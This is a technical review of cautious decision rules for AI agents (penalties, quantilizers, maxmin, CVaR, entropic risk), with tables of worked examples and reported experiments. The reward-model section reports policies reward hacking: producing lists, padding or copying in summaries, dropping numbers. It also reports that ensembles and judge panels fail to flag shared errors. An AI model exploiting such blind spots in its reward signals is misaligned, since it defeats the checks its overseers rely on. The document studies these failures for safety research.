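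In their experiment with two gambling-machine arms, Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on data from the familiar arm only. The models' predictions nearly matched for that arm and differed about ten times as much for the other. The neutral agent trained on both the optimistic and the pessimistic models, so it learned to test the unfamiliar arm before choosing which arm to keep using. Ni and colleagues also constructed a similar problem in which they could prove that the neutral agent beats a maxmin agent by a definite margin. The proof assumes that the true world has a positive posterior probability, and it doesn't show that such cases are typical.

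They then built a practical algorithm called NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian", and tested it on 33 datasets from simulated robot tasks. NEUBAY uses an ensemble of 100 models, a policy with memory, and no uncertainty penalty. The table compares its average normalized score with that of the best competing algorithm. For the last two groups, the comparison includes only competitors that also learn a model of the environment.

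| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running and hopping (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage. With medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. The results support the claim that an agent can often do without a penalty, but not the claim that neutrality is generally better.

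Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects, and no single penalty worked for all tasks. On one hopping dataset with narrow coverage, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice on these benchmarks. Designers who cannot run trials would need another way to choose these settings.

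Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs long simulations to avoid overestimation. The agent values an action by adding the rewards from a simulated sequence of steps to its own estimate of what follows. That estimate is the part most likely to be far too high, and longer simulations give it less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. NEUBAY's simulations often ran for 64 to 512 steps, while most earlier methods stopped within 20.

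Long simulations can drift from reality, so NEUBAY ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. When Ni and colleagues lowered this limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, simulations became shorter and scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets. The limit is itself a form of caution about extrapolation, although it doesn't lower an action's value as a penalty does.

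The experiments provide less evidence about adaptation. Removing the agent's memory reduced the average on the D4RL running and hopping tasks only from 80.1 to 75.8, and slightly raised it on the NeoRL ones. Memory was essential in the mazes, where the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without it. Ni and colleagues note in a position paper that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent improves after release, and propose scoring agents over several episodes in a variety of environments.

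The same paper gives evidence for its warning that nearly abandoned actions are hard to recover. Recent studies of language models suggest that reinforcement learning often changes how often existing behaviours occur without adding new ones. If the first stage of training almost eliminates a behaviour, that behaviour may then occur too rarely for the model to learn that it is good.

### When one trial is irreversible

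Adaptation helps only if the agent can still act after a bad result. In the earlier case with 100 rounds, the agent could return to C after one trial of E revealed which hypothesis was true. In an irreversible version, a trial of E under Trap locks the agent into −60 for every round.

| Plan | Fine | Trap, reversible | Trap, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| C throughout | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Try E, then take the best action still possible | 2,000 | 633 | −6,000 |

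If the agent can recover, trying E has a mean of 1,863 and beats choosing C throughout unless the probability of Trap exceeds 95%, so the neutral agent hardly needs to know that probability. Recovery also removes much of the disagreement between neutral and risk-averse agents. A CVaR agent that can recover tries E if α is above 0.105, whereas α must exceed 0.7 if it chooses only once.

If the trial is irreversible, the mean falls to 1,200. The risk-neutral agent still takes E, but E now beats C only if the probability of Trap is below 16%. The agent's choice therefore depends on a probability that no trial of E supports, and the agent cannot correct the choice afterwards.

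A defender of neutrality can answer that the neutral agent already counts irreversible losses, and would refuse E without any added caution if the loss from being locked in were ten times as large. This is right if the agent's probabilities are accurate. Risk aversion adds a limited margin for error. With α = 0.5, the agent prefers E to C only if it puts the probability of Trap below 8%, compared with 16% for the neutral agent. The risk-averse agent would still take E if it mistakenly put that probability at 1%.

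Ni and colleagues accept that designers may want to bring back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical, and they acknowledge in their position paper that an adaptive agent can also be risk-averse. Brown and colleagues illustrate how the right degree of caution depends on the stakes: a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can continue with little risk, while a self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes.

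## Where the four rules coincide and where they part

All four rules fit one formula. Each looks for the policy with the highest

lowest value, over a set of possibilities, of (the policy's average value + a price).

Each rule can be written as choosing a policy against an imaginary adversary, who sees the policy and then picks a possibility from a set, sometimes incurring a penalty for the choice. Maxmin has this form by definition, without a penalty. The other rules use different sets, and only entropic risk needs a penalty. Two rules coincide whenever their adversaries can do the same damage to every policy.

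### Penalties: a separate range for every action

Suppose an action's true value may lie anywhere from its estimate minus the penalty to its estimate plus the penalty, and the value of one action does not restrict the values of the others. The adversary then sets every action's value to its score, the estimate minus the penalty. A policy's worst-case value is therefore its average score, so the best policy always takes the action with the highest score, as the penalty rule does. For a single choice from fixed data, Xiao and colleagues treat "pessimistic", "distributionally robust" and "risk-averse" as names for this one rule.

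In the five-action example with λ = 3, the lower ends of the ranges are 0 for D and −60 for E, their values under Trap. For each policy, the penalty rule therefore gives the same worst-case value as maxmin over Fine and Trap, and both rules choose C.

A ban on unrecorded actions is an extreme case of maxmin. Ni and colleagues prove that an agent considering only recorded actions behaves like a maxmin agent that expects the lowest possible reward forever after any unrecorded action. With a discount factor of 0.99, this outcome is 100 times as bad as receiving the lowest reward once.

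### Quantilizers: a budget of hidden costs

The quantilizer's adversary subtracts hidden costs from the proxy reward. No cost can be negative, and the costs can average at most k under the base distribution. A cost on an action uses up the budget in proportion to the action's base probability and hurts the agent in proportion to its new probability. The adversary therefore does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the action with the highest density ratio, and the worst-case value is

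mean proxy reward − k × (largest density ratio).

No policy with a largest ratio of 1/q has a higher mean proxy reward than the q-quantilizer, so the best reply is always a quantilizer, with a q that depends on k. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, describes how varying q gives the best available combinations of proxy reward and protection against hidden costs.

| Limit on the average hidden cost (k) | Best q in the five-action example |
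|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 1 (imitation) |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Below 0.1 | 0.05 (always D) |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 raises the largest ratio by 1 and the mean proxy reward by 0.8, so it is worthwhile only if k is below 0.8. Lowering q further to 0.2 raises the largest ratio by 3 and the mean proxy reward by 0.9, so it is worthwhile only if k is below 0.3. If the proxy hardly distinguishes between actions, imitation is best, because the agent has little to gain by departing from past behaviour.

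### CVaR: a limit on changing the probabilities

The adversary for CVaR can multiply the probability of each hypothesis by any factor from 0 to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. To make the average outcome as bad as possible, it raises the probability of the worst hypothesis to its limit, then that of the next worst, until it has assigned all the probability. The hypotheses it has raised are the worst fraction α of the original distribution, so the resulting average is the CVaR.

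With α = 0.5, the adversary doubles Trap's probability to 0.2, which lowers D to 8 and E to 4. With α at 0.1 or below, the adversary can make Trap certain, and the agent chooses as a maxmin agent would.

A quantilizer reweights actions as CVaR reweights outcomes, but in the opposite direction. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) defines CVaR as the lowest average obtainable by multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by factors between 0 and 1/α. A q-quantilizer multiplies the base probabilities of actions by factors between 0 and 1/q to produce the highest average proxy reward. Its mean proxy reward is therefore the average over the fraction q of past behaviour with the highest proxy reward. All its caution comes from the 1/q limit, because it maximizes proxy reward within that limit.

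*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves that the CVaR of the total cost over a sequence of decisions equals the worst expected cost when the adversary can change the transition probabilities within a budget shared across the whole sequence. Caution builds up when an agent applies CVaR at every step because the adversary then gets a new budget each time. In the example of two coin tosses with α = 0.5, a shared budget lets the adversary at most double the probability of two tails, to 1/2. With a new budget at each toss, it can make two tails certain.

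*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* extends the result to an agent that is also unsure which world it is in. The adversary can change both the agent's initial beliefs and the probabilities of later chance events, as long as no complete history becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. This single limit covers both making bad luck more likely and shifting the agent's beliefs toward worse worlds.

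### Entropic risk: a price for changing the probabilities

The adversary for entropic risk can choose any probabilities Q for the hypotheses, but it pays for departing from the posterior P. The agent's value is the lowest, over all Q, of

average value under Q + KL(Q, P)/θ,

where KL(Q, P) is the KL divergence of Q from P. Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each posterior probability by e^(−θ × value) and rescales the results to add up to one. Substituting the definition of the divergence turns the expression above into

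entropic value + KL(Q, Q*)/θ.

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*, so the lowest value is the entropic value.

With θ = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of Trap from 10% to 23% against D and to 99.7% against E. D's entropic value is 8.4 and E's is −37, so the agent takes D.

The adversary can make Trap certain by incurring a penalty of ln(10)/θ, which is 23 at θ = 0.1. E's entropic value therefore cannot exceed −60 + 23 = −37, however much E is worth under Fine. CVaR has no such upper limit when α is above 0.1. If E were worth 1,000 under Fine, its CVaR at α = 0.5 would be 788, and the agent would take it.

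Hahami and colleagues use the entropic formula to connect three ways of combining reward models. The formula approaches the average of the models' scores as θ approaches zero, and the lowest score as θ grows without limit. The third way, the average minus θ/2 times the variance, matches the formula exactly when the scores are normally distributed and approximates it otherwise. At θ = 0.1, the approximation gives 8.55 for D, close to the exact 8.4, but −16.8 for E instead of −37. A variance penalty can therefore be too lenient about a rare disaster as well as too harsh.

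Ni and colleagues derive a similar variance penalty for sequences of decisions, where the variance comes from chance in the true environment. Designers usually replace it with the variance across an ensemble, which reflects both chance and ignorance, so the derivation only loosely supports the penalty agents use in practice.

CVaR and entropic risk are examples of a general result that Grand-Clément presents. A risk measure is a worst case over some set of probabilities, with no price, if it has four properties:

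- A result that is at least as good in every case never gets a lower score.
- Adding a sure payment raises the score by that payment.
- A weighted average of two results scores at least the same average of their scores.
- Multiplying every result by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.

Entropic risk lacks the last property, which is why it needs a penalty term. In the five-action example, an agent with θ = 0.2 takes D. If every value doubled, it would act as if θ were 0.4 and take C. The doubling would not change a CVaR agent's choice.

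Replacing the penalty on KL divergence with a fixed limit restores the property and gives the entropic value at risk. At a level of 0.5, this measure lets the adversary raise Trap's probability to 58%, compared with 20% under CVaR, so the agent takes C instead of D. Agents with the same nominal level of risk aversion can therefore differ a lot in caution.

### Actions that insure each other

In the five-action example, Trap is the worse hypothesis for both D and E, so combining D and E gives no protection. Suppose instead that an agent has three actions and considers two hypotheses equally likely.

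| Policy | Worth under the first hypothesis | Worth under the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 3 | 3 |
| Fair coin toss between X and Y | 5 | 5 |

Maxmin over the two hypotheses chooses the coin toss, which earns 5 on average under either one. A penalty that covers the possible errors chooses Z and earns 3, because its separate ranges for X and Y allow both to be worth 0 at the same time, which is impossible under either hypothesis.

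The agent finds the hedge only if the penalty applies to the policy as a whole. Reducing a penalty that applies to each option separately does not help. X and Y each have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. With λ below 0.4, they score higher than Z, but the coin toss scores no higher than X or Y alone, so the agent has no reason to mix them. Under a penalty on the whole policy, the errors cancel out, so the coin toss has no uncertainty and scores 5. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both kinds of penalty for language models, and measures uncertainty relative to a reference because human preferences only compare responses.

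The same distinction appears in robust Markov decision processes. Randomizing does not improve the worst case if the adversary can choose separately for every action, as *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains. It can help if the adversary's choices for the actions in one situation depend on each other, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that every optimal policy may then be random.

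A CVaR agent also finds the hedge if it averages over its own coin toss before applying CVaR across the hypotheses. If it applies CVaR to individual outcomes instead, the toss looks as risky as X, because it yields either 10 or 0. With α = 0.5, this agent takes Z.

A quantilizer may mix X and Y without aiming to hedge. If people take X 60% of the time, Y 10% and Z 30%, a 0.7-quantilizer takes X six times as often as Y. Under the second hypothesis, this mix earns only 1.4, less than Z would.

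### What the agent must know, and when it leaves the familiar

The rules also differ in what designers must provide. A penalty needs an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for every action. Maxmin over possible worlds needs a list of hypotheses, and the risk measures also need a probability for each. The quantilizer needs a base distribution and a ranking but no hypotheses, so it would avoid E even if nobody had thought of Trap. Maxmin can do the same if its set of rewards depends only on how the proxy performs under the base distribution, as in the work of Liu and colleagues on correlated rewards.

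This advantage becomes a drawback under the fault that makes A to D worth −30 each and E worth 8 under Fine and −72 under Trap. The quantilizer still chooses among A to D and gets −30 at any q. E's base probability is zero, so the quantilizer's adversary can assign E an unlimited penalty without using any of its budget. The agent would therefore not try E, however large the loss from A to D.

The other adversaries can lower E's value by only a limited amount. E's worst-case value is −72 with λ = 3, with maxmin over Fine and Trap, or with CVaR at α = 0.1. Agents with these settings also keep to the familiar actions when those are worth −30, but they would switch to E if the familiar actions fell below −72. Agents with milder settings switch to E when the familiar actions are worth −30.

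The rules also differ in whether an agent benefits from remembering the past. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by adding an unknown penalty to the reward. The best policy can always ignore the past, because the agent never observes the penalty and so cannot learn where it lies. Maxmin over fixed worlds may require memory, as in Grand-Clément's example, where only one of two actions earns a reward.

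### Choices in the five-action example

The table gives each rule's choice in the original example and under the fault. Every agent except the quantilizers has to pick a single action.

| Rule | Original choice | Worth under Fine | Worth under Trap | Under the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizer | E | 20 | −60 | Takes E |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | D | 10 | 0 | Takes E |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | C | 7 | 7 | Takes E |
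| Penalty, λ = 3 | C | 7 | 7 | Stays |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | B 60%, C 30%, D 10% | 6.7 | 5.7 | Stays |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | C 75%, D 25% | 7.75 | 5.25 | Stays |
| Maxmin over Fine and Trap | C | 7 | 7 | Stays |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | C | 7 | 7 | Takes E |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | D | 10 | 0 | Takes E |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | D | 10 | 0 | Stays |

An agent using the penalty with λ = 1 and one using CVaR with α = 0.25 both take the safe action when there is one and try E when the familiar actions turn bad. But if E were worth −200 under Trap during the fault, both would stay with a familiar action worth −30.

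If the agents could randomize, only the entropic agent's choices would change. Under the fault, it would choose E 26% of the time. A small chance of E improves the average, and the adversary gains little from reweighting the hypotheses unless more is at stake.

All these rules judge a policy by its own worst value. An agent could instead minimize its worst regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy for the same hypothesis. Always taking C has a regret of 13 under Fine, where E earns 20. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret takes D 96% of the time and E 4%, for a regret of 9.6 under either hypothesis. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for regret because training on a wrong reward makes a policy fall short of the best policy. In its experiments with language models, maximizing the worst-case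 value was systematically too pessimistic. Regret is less suitable when the main concern is disaster, because a missed gain under Fine counts as much as an equal loss under Trap.

### The rules against the five requirements

| Requirement | Penalty | Quantilizer | Maxmin over worlds | CVaR | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsupported estimates have no pull | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
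| 2. The loss against the baseline has a limit | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| 3. Missing data do not count as proof of harm | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Caution fades with evidence | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The guarantee tolerates errors | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

**Requirement 1.** The quantilizer never takes E, however high E's estimated value is. A high enough estimate outweighs any fixed penalty, and a high enough value under Fine can make a CVaR agent take E. A rise under Fine alone has no effect on a maxmin agent and a limited effect on an entropic-risk agent, but an error that raises E's value under both hypotheses can make either agent take E.

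The marks for **requirement 2** assume that each rule describes the uncertainty correctly. If the penalty is at least as large as the errors, the loss is at most twice the average penalty under the base distribution. With k = 0.45, a 0.2-quantilizer earns 1.7 points more proxy reward than the base distribution and its hidden cost is at most 1.8 points higher, so it does at most 0.1 points worse overall.

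Maxmin guarantees at least the base distribution's worst-case result, but it may do much worse than the base distribution under a more favourable hypothesis. If the base distribution earns 100 under one hypothesis and 5 under another, maxmin prefers a certain 6, and so earns 94 less than the base distribution if the first hypothesis is true. Designers can prevent this by having the agent maximize its smallest advantage over the base distribution across the hypotheses.

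CVaR doesn't limit how far the agent can fall behind the base distribution, because a large gain under one hypothesis can make up for a large loss under another. Entropic risk limits this loss under the hypothesis that is worst for the base distribution, because the adversary can make that hypothesis certain for a known penalty. At θ = 0.1, the agent falls behind by at most about 23 under Trap. If Trap had a probability of one in a million, the limit would be roughly 138, so entropic risk protects only weakly against unlikely disasters. Under a hypothesis that is better for the base distribution, the agent may give up much more, as a maxmin agent may. If past behaviour were equally likely to earn 100 or 5, an entropic agent with θ = 0.1 would prefer a certain 12, and would give up 88 if past behaviour would have earned 100.

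**Requirement 3.** An agent with a finite penalty or a risk measure abandons the familiar actions once they are bad enough, but a quantilizer never does. A maxmin agent's behaviour depends on the set. With Fine and Trap, it eventually tries E. If the set allows an untried action to have the lowest possible value, no familiar action can be worse than that, so the agent never has to try E.

Penalties based on the number of trials shrink as data accumulate, while a quantilizer's limits stay the same until designers update the base distribution. Maxmin doesn't use probabilities, so it becomes less cautious only if designers remove hypotheses that the data contradict.

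As the probability of Trap falls, a CVaR agent with α = 0.5 starts to prefer E below about 7%, while an entropic agent with θ = 0.1 does so only below about 0.06%. Both thresholds assume that the agent averages over chance outcomes before applying the risk measure. An agent that applies the measure to individual outcomes keeps avoiding variable actions, however well it knows them.

Each rule tolerates some errors but not others. For example, maxmin is unaffected by wrong probabilities but vulnerable to a missing hypothesis. A quantilizer multiplies an error in k by 1/q.

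## When the penalty, the set or the posterior is wrong

The guarantee for an uncertainty penalty requires every penalty to be at least as large as the error in that action's estimate. Suppose some penalties are too small, and let η (eta, here unrelated to the hidden cost in Kosoy's rule) be the amount by which an action's error can exceed its penalty. We can repeat the argument behind the original bound and compare the agent's choice with any other action:

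1. The chosen action's true value is at least its score minus its η.
2. Its score is at least as high as the comparison action's score.
3. The comparison action's score is at least its true value minus twice its penalty and minus its η.

The agent's loss relative to the comparison action is therefore at most

2 × penalty on the comparison action + η of the comparison action + η of the chosen action.

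If every η is zero, this is the earlier bound of twice the penalty. Otherwise, good data on one good action are not enough, because the last term depends on which action the agent chooses. An action's score equals its true value plus any overestimate that the penalty fails to cancel. Among equally good actions, the agent picks the one with the largest remaining overestimate. The penalized score is still an imperfect proxy, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too.

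A set of penalties can fail even when each one is nearly always sufficient. If each of 1,000 penalties independently has a 99% probability of covering its action's error, about ten will be too small, and the probability that all are sufficient is 0.004%. Jin and colleagues therefore require the penalties to cover all the errors at once.

The decomposition of the loss gives a similar result over a sequence of decisions. The shortfalls raise the bound by the average η at each step, summed along both the optimal path and the agent's own path. If η averages 0.5 over ten decisions on the agent's path, that path adds 5 to the bound.

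### Trap at 0.01 instead of 0.1

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.1 for Trap, but the agent's posterior gives it only 0.01. The mean estimates rise to 9.9 for D and 19.2 for E, and the standard deviations fall to 1.0 and 8.0. With λ = 1, the scores are 7 for C, 8.9 for D and 11.2 for E, so the agent takes E.

| Rule | Trap at 0.1 | Trap at 0.01 | Trap left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1 | C | E | E |
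| CVaR, α = 0.2 | C | E | E |
| Maxmin over the most probable worlds, β = 0.95 | C | E | E |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | D | D | E |
| Maxmin over all listed worlds | C | C | E |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | C 75%, D 25% | C 75%, D 25% | C 75%, D 25% |

If Trap is true, the error on E is 79.2 and the penalty covers only 8.0 of it, so η is 71.2. C has no penalty and no error, so the bound allows a loss of 71.2 relative to C. The actual loss is 67, because E is worth −60 and C is worth 7.

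The mistake has lowered the estimated danger through both the mean and the standard deviation. λ must now be about 10, instead of 3, to cover the errors under Trap. With λ = 3 the agent still takes C, but C's score is less than 0.1 above D's.

Maxmin over both hypotheses doesn't use their probabilities, so it still chooses C. If the designers never thought of Trap, it chooses E, like the other rules except the quantilizer. The quantilizer's choice is the same in every column, because D and C keep their places in the ranking and E has no base probability.

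### When the true world is not in the set

Maxmin guarantees that the chosen policy is worth at least W, its lowest value in any world in the set, provided the true world is in the set. If it is not, let d be the most by which any policy's value in the closest world in the set exceeds its true value. The chosen policy is worth at least W in that closest world, so its true value is at least W − d. Without a limit on d, the policy's true value has no guaranteed minimum.

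With only Fine in the set, W is 20. Trap is 80 away from Fine, because Fine overrates E by 80. The guarantee falls to −60, which is exactly what the agent gets.

A large distance is harmless if it concerns only actions the agent avoids. If E were really worth −6,000, an agent with both Fine and Trap in its set would still take C and get 7. But maxmin gives the agent no reason to avoid an action whose dangers are missing from the set. Suppose nobody has tried a sixth action, F, and the designers can't think of any way it could fail, so it is worth 8 under both hypotheses. The agent then prefers F to C, although only C's value comes from experience.

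Small distances add up over a sequence of decisions. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so that the total is at most 100. Suppose also that the true probability of any set of next situations differs by at most ε from its probability in some world in the set. The value of a policy in the two worlds then differs by at most

0.99 × ε × 100².

For ε = 0.001 this limit is 9.9. The actual loss can come close to that, since an overlooked 0.1% risk, at every step, of entering a situation that gives no further reward lowers a total reward of 100 to 91. For ε = 0.01 the limit is 99, so the guarantee is almost useless.

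The safety theorem of Cohen and Hutter fails in a similar way. It limits the probability that the agent causes an unprecedented event to (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the ratio of its doctored copy's prior probability to w. With β = 0.999 and c = 0.1, the limit exceeds 1 when w is below 0.01, so it rules nothing out.

If the true world is not among those the agent considers, the proof fails at the step that keeps the doctored world in the set. Evidence rarely lowers the true world's probability by much, but it can reduce the probability of a merely similar world, and of that world's doctored copy, almost to zero. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by letting the agent consider every world that a program could simulate, but a workable approximation will have to leave some out.

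### When the posterior has the wrong weights

CVaR can protect against some errors in the agent's probabilities, because it is the policy's lowest mean value over all distributions that give no hypothesis more than 1/α times the agent's probability. If the correct posterior is one of these distributions, the policy's mean value under it is at least the CVaR that the agent computed.

With Trap at 0.01 and α = 0.2, the CVaR guarantee holds if Trap's correct probability is at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The correct probability is 0.1, which exceeds this limit by 0.05. In general, the correct mean can be below the computed CVaR by at most the total excess probability times the range of possible values. For E, this maximum is 0.05 × 80 = 4. The agent computes a CVaR of 16 and E's correct mean is 12, so the shortfall equals the maximum.

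Lowering α to 0.1 restores the guarantee, but the agent still takes E. The guarantee concerns the average under the correct posterior, and E has the highest average when Trap has a probability of 0.1. To be as cautious as it was before the mistake, the agent needs an α of 0.02, a tenth of the original. A tenfold error in the probability of a disaster requires a tenfold reduction in α, which designers have no reason to make if they do not know about the error.

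Multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α still gives zero, so no α protects the agent against a hypothesis that the posterior excludes. This matters in practice because agents often use an ensemble as their posterior. Ni and colleagues give each of N models a probability of 1/N and every other model zero. Once α is at or below 1/N, the CVaR is the worst member's value, so lowering α further has no effect.

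### Reward models that make the same mistakes

An ensemble with many members can still leave out a hypothesis, because the members may all be wrong in the same way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early test with reward models, used a separate reward model as the true reward and got encouraging results. When best-of-N sampling used the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, true reward did not decline as N grew. In reinforcement learning, preventing the decline also required a small KL penalty.

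*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached more negative conclusions with real preference data. It compared ensembles of five reward models that shared one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In one test, the policy wrote several summaries of an online post and the reward model or ensemble picked the best. The chosen summary beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretrained model and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble.

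Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. About 8% of responses in one preference dataset were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble's members rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize. *Helping or Herding?* suggests that the policy had moved to responses far from the training data, where all the members extrapolated wrongly in the same direction.

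Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can be misleading. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ. Then:

- the error of their average score has the variance σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J);
- their expected disagreement, the variance of their scores around the average, is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J.

The error variance of the judges' average and the disagreement among the judges always add up to σ². With five judges and σ = 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8 if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. A penalty based on disagreement is therefore smallest when the average is least reliable.

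They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If an answer's true value were 10 points lower and every judge overrated it by 10 more points, the scores would be the same. In the five-action example, an ensemble whose members all value E at 20 gives the same scores whether E is worth 20 or −60. An agent that knows only the ensemble's scores therefore cannot calculate η.

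Errors that judges share do more harm when the search covers more answers. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, choosing the best-scoring of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v × ln K) on average, where v is the error variance of the average score. This bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a question, since it does not affect the choice. By this formula, five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 have the same bound with ten answers as five independent judges have with 1,000.

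In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

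All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A penalty for disagreement would have been zero on all 29. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible. But the result was similar in a test of judging which of two responses is better, where the nine votes carried only as much information as two independent votes.

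Afrin and Shihab also tested whether cautious ways of combining reward models' scores help. Five reward models scored 32 answers that a language model wrote to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer to 12 questions. Ranking answers by their lowest score, or by their average minus an uncertainty penalty, gave 13 each, a difference that could easily be chance. Using five models instead of one improved the choices slightly. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could not have detected a small advantage for any method.

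Singha's method assumes that disagreement limits the proxy's error, and a shared mistake also violates that assumption. In a grid world with three traps that gave misleading rewards, the method reduced reward hacking by 93.6%, but the agent still visited the traps 274 times over 100 episodes. Reaching the goal was worth 10, but the agent's reward averaged only 1.23 per episode, so it probably seldom got there.

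### World models that miss a change

In model-based offline learning, an ensemble predicts what will happen next, and designers use disagreement among its members to penalize or cut short simulated plans. Earlier research found that disagreement rises on unfamiliar data, and both Ni and colleagues and *UNIQ* (2026) cite this finding in support of ensembles. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, object that the standard tests change only the inputs, for example by corrupting images, and not how the world responds to a given action.

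Khan and Šiljak tested both kinds of change on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Three models predicted the features that a fixed image-processing network would extract from the robot's next camera view. Khan and Šiljak then compared the models' disagreement with their error about the block's position. Each number in the table is a ratio to the value from the same run without the change.

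| Change | Error about the block | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.07 |

Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement among the models by 13%, more than either change in friction did. On the slippery floor, the models became much less accurate but disagreed less. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

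Unfamiliar actions, the main concern in offline learning, produced a milder version of the same failure. After ten simulated steps, the error was 2.6 times as large as with familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. A penalty proportional to disagreement and scaled to equal the error on familiar actions would be less than half the error on unfamiliar ones.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure on the slippery floor to the models' inputs: the models received three recent camera views but didn't use the block's movement between them. All the training data had the same friction, so the models didn't need to learn what a different friction would look like. In the terms used above, every member of the ensemble gave a slippery floor zero probability. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to help unless its members also learn to use the block's movement.

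The experiment covers one task and three models, which had much less training than the published model they copied. The published model also ignored the block's movement, though. In familiar conditions, disagreement did help predict the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match). But the correlation fell to 0.22 after 15 simulated steps, and agents use disagreement mostly to judge such simulations.

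In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in another kind of image-based world model. Long simulations drifted toward situations that the data covered well, so the ensemble's disagreement shrank even as the simulations moved further from reality. They note that ensembles have worked better when the model receives a few direct measurements, such as joint angles, instead of images. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift, and disagreement kept growing in their simulations.

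An inadequate penalty can still be better than none. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trained an image-based agent offline with a penalty for disagreement and concluded that the penalty was not enough for safety, especially in its harder setting. Without the penalty, the agent overestimated values so badly that it learned nothing useful.

### What the remedies cost

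Adding the same safety margin to every penalty leaves the agent's choice unchanged. The larger penalties may cover the errors, but the bound then holds only because it allows a larger loss. Raising λ can change the choice, but not if all ensemble members agree about E, because E's penalty is then zero at any λ.

Designers can instead enlarge the set of hypotheses. Adding Trap protects the agent if Trap is true and leaves it 13 points worse off if Fine is true. This works only if somebody thinks of Trap. A set that allows any value for an untried action always includes the true value, but the agent will then refuse every untried action.

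More varied ensembles are another way to include missing hypotheses. Pretraining the members separately helped in *Helping or Herding?*, but it is expensive. Adding judges alone achieves little: the last four judges in Kohli's panel together added only 0.22 of an independent vote. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

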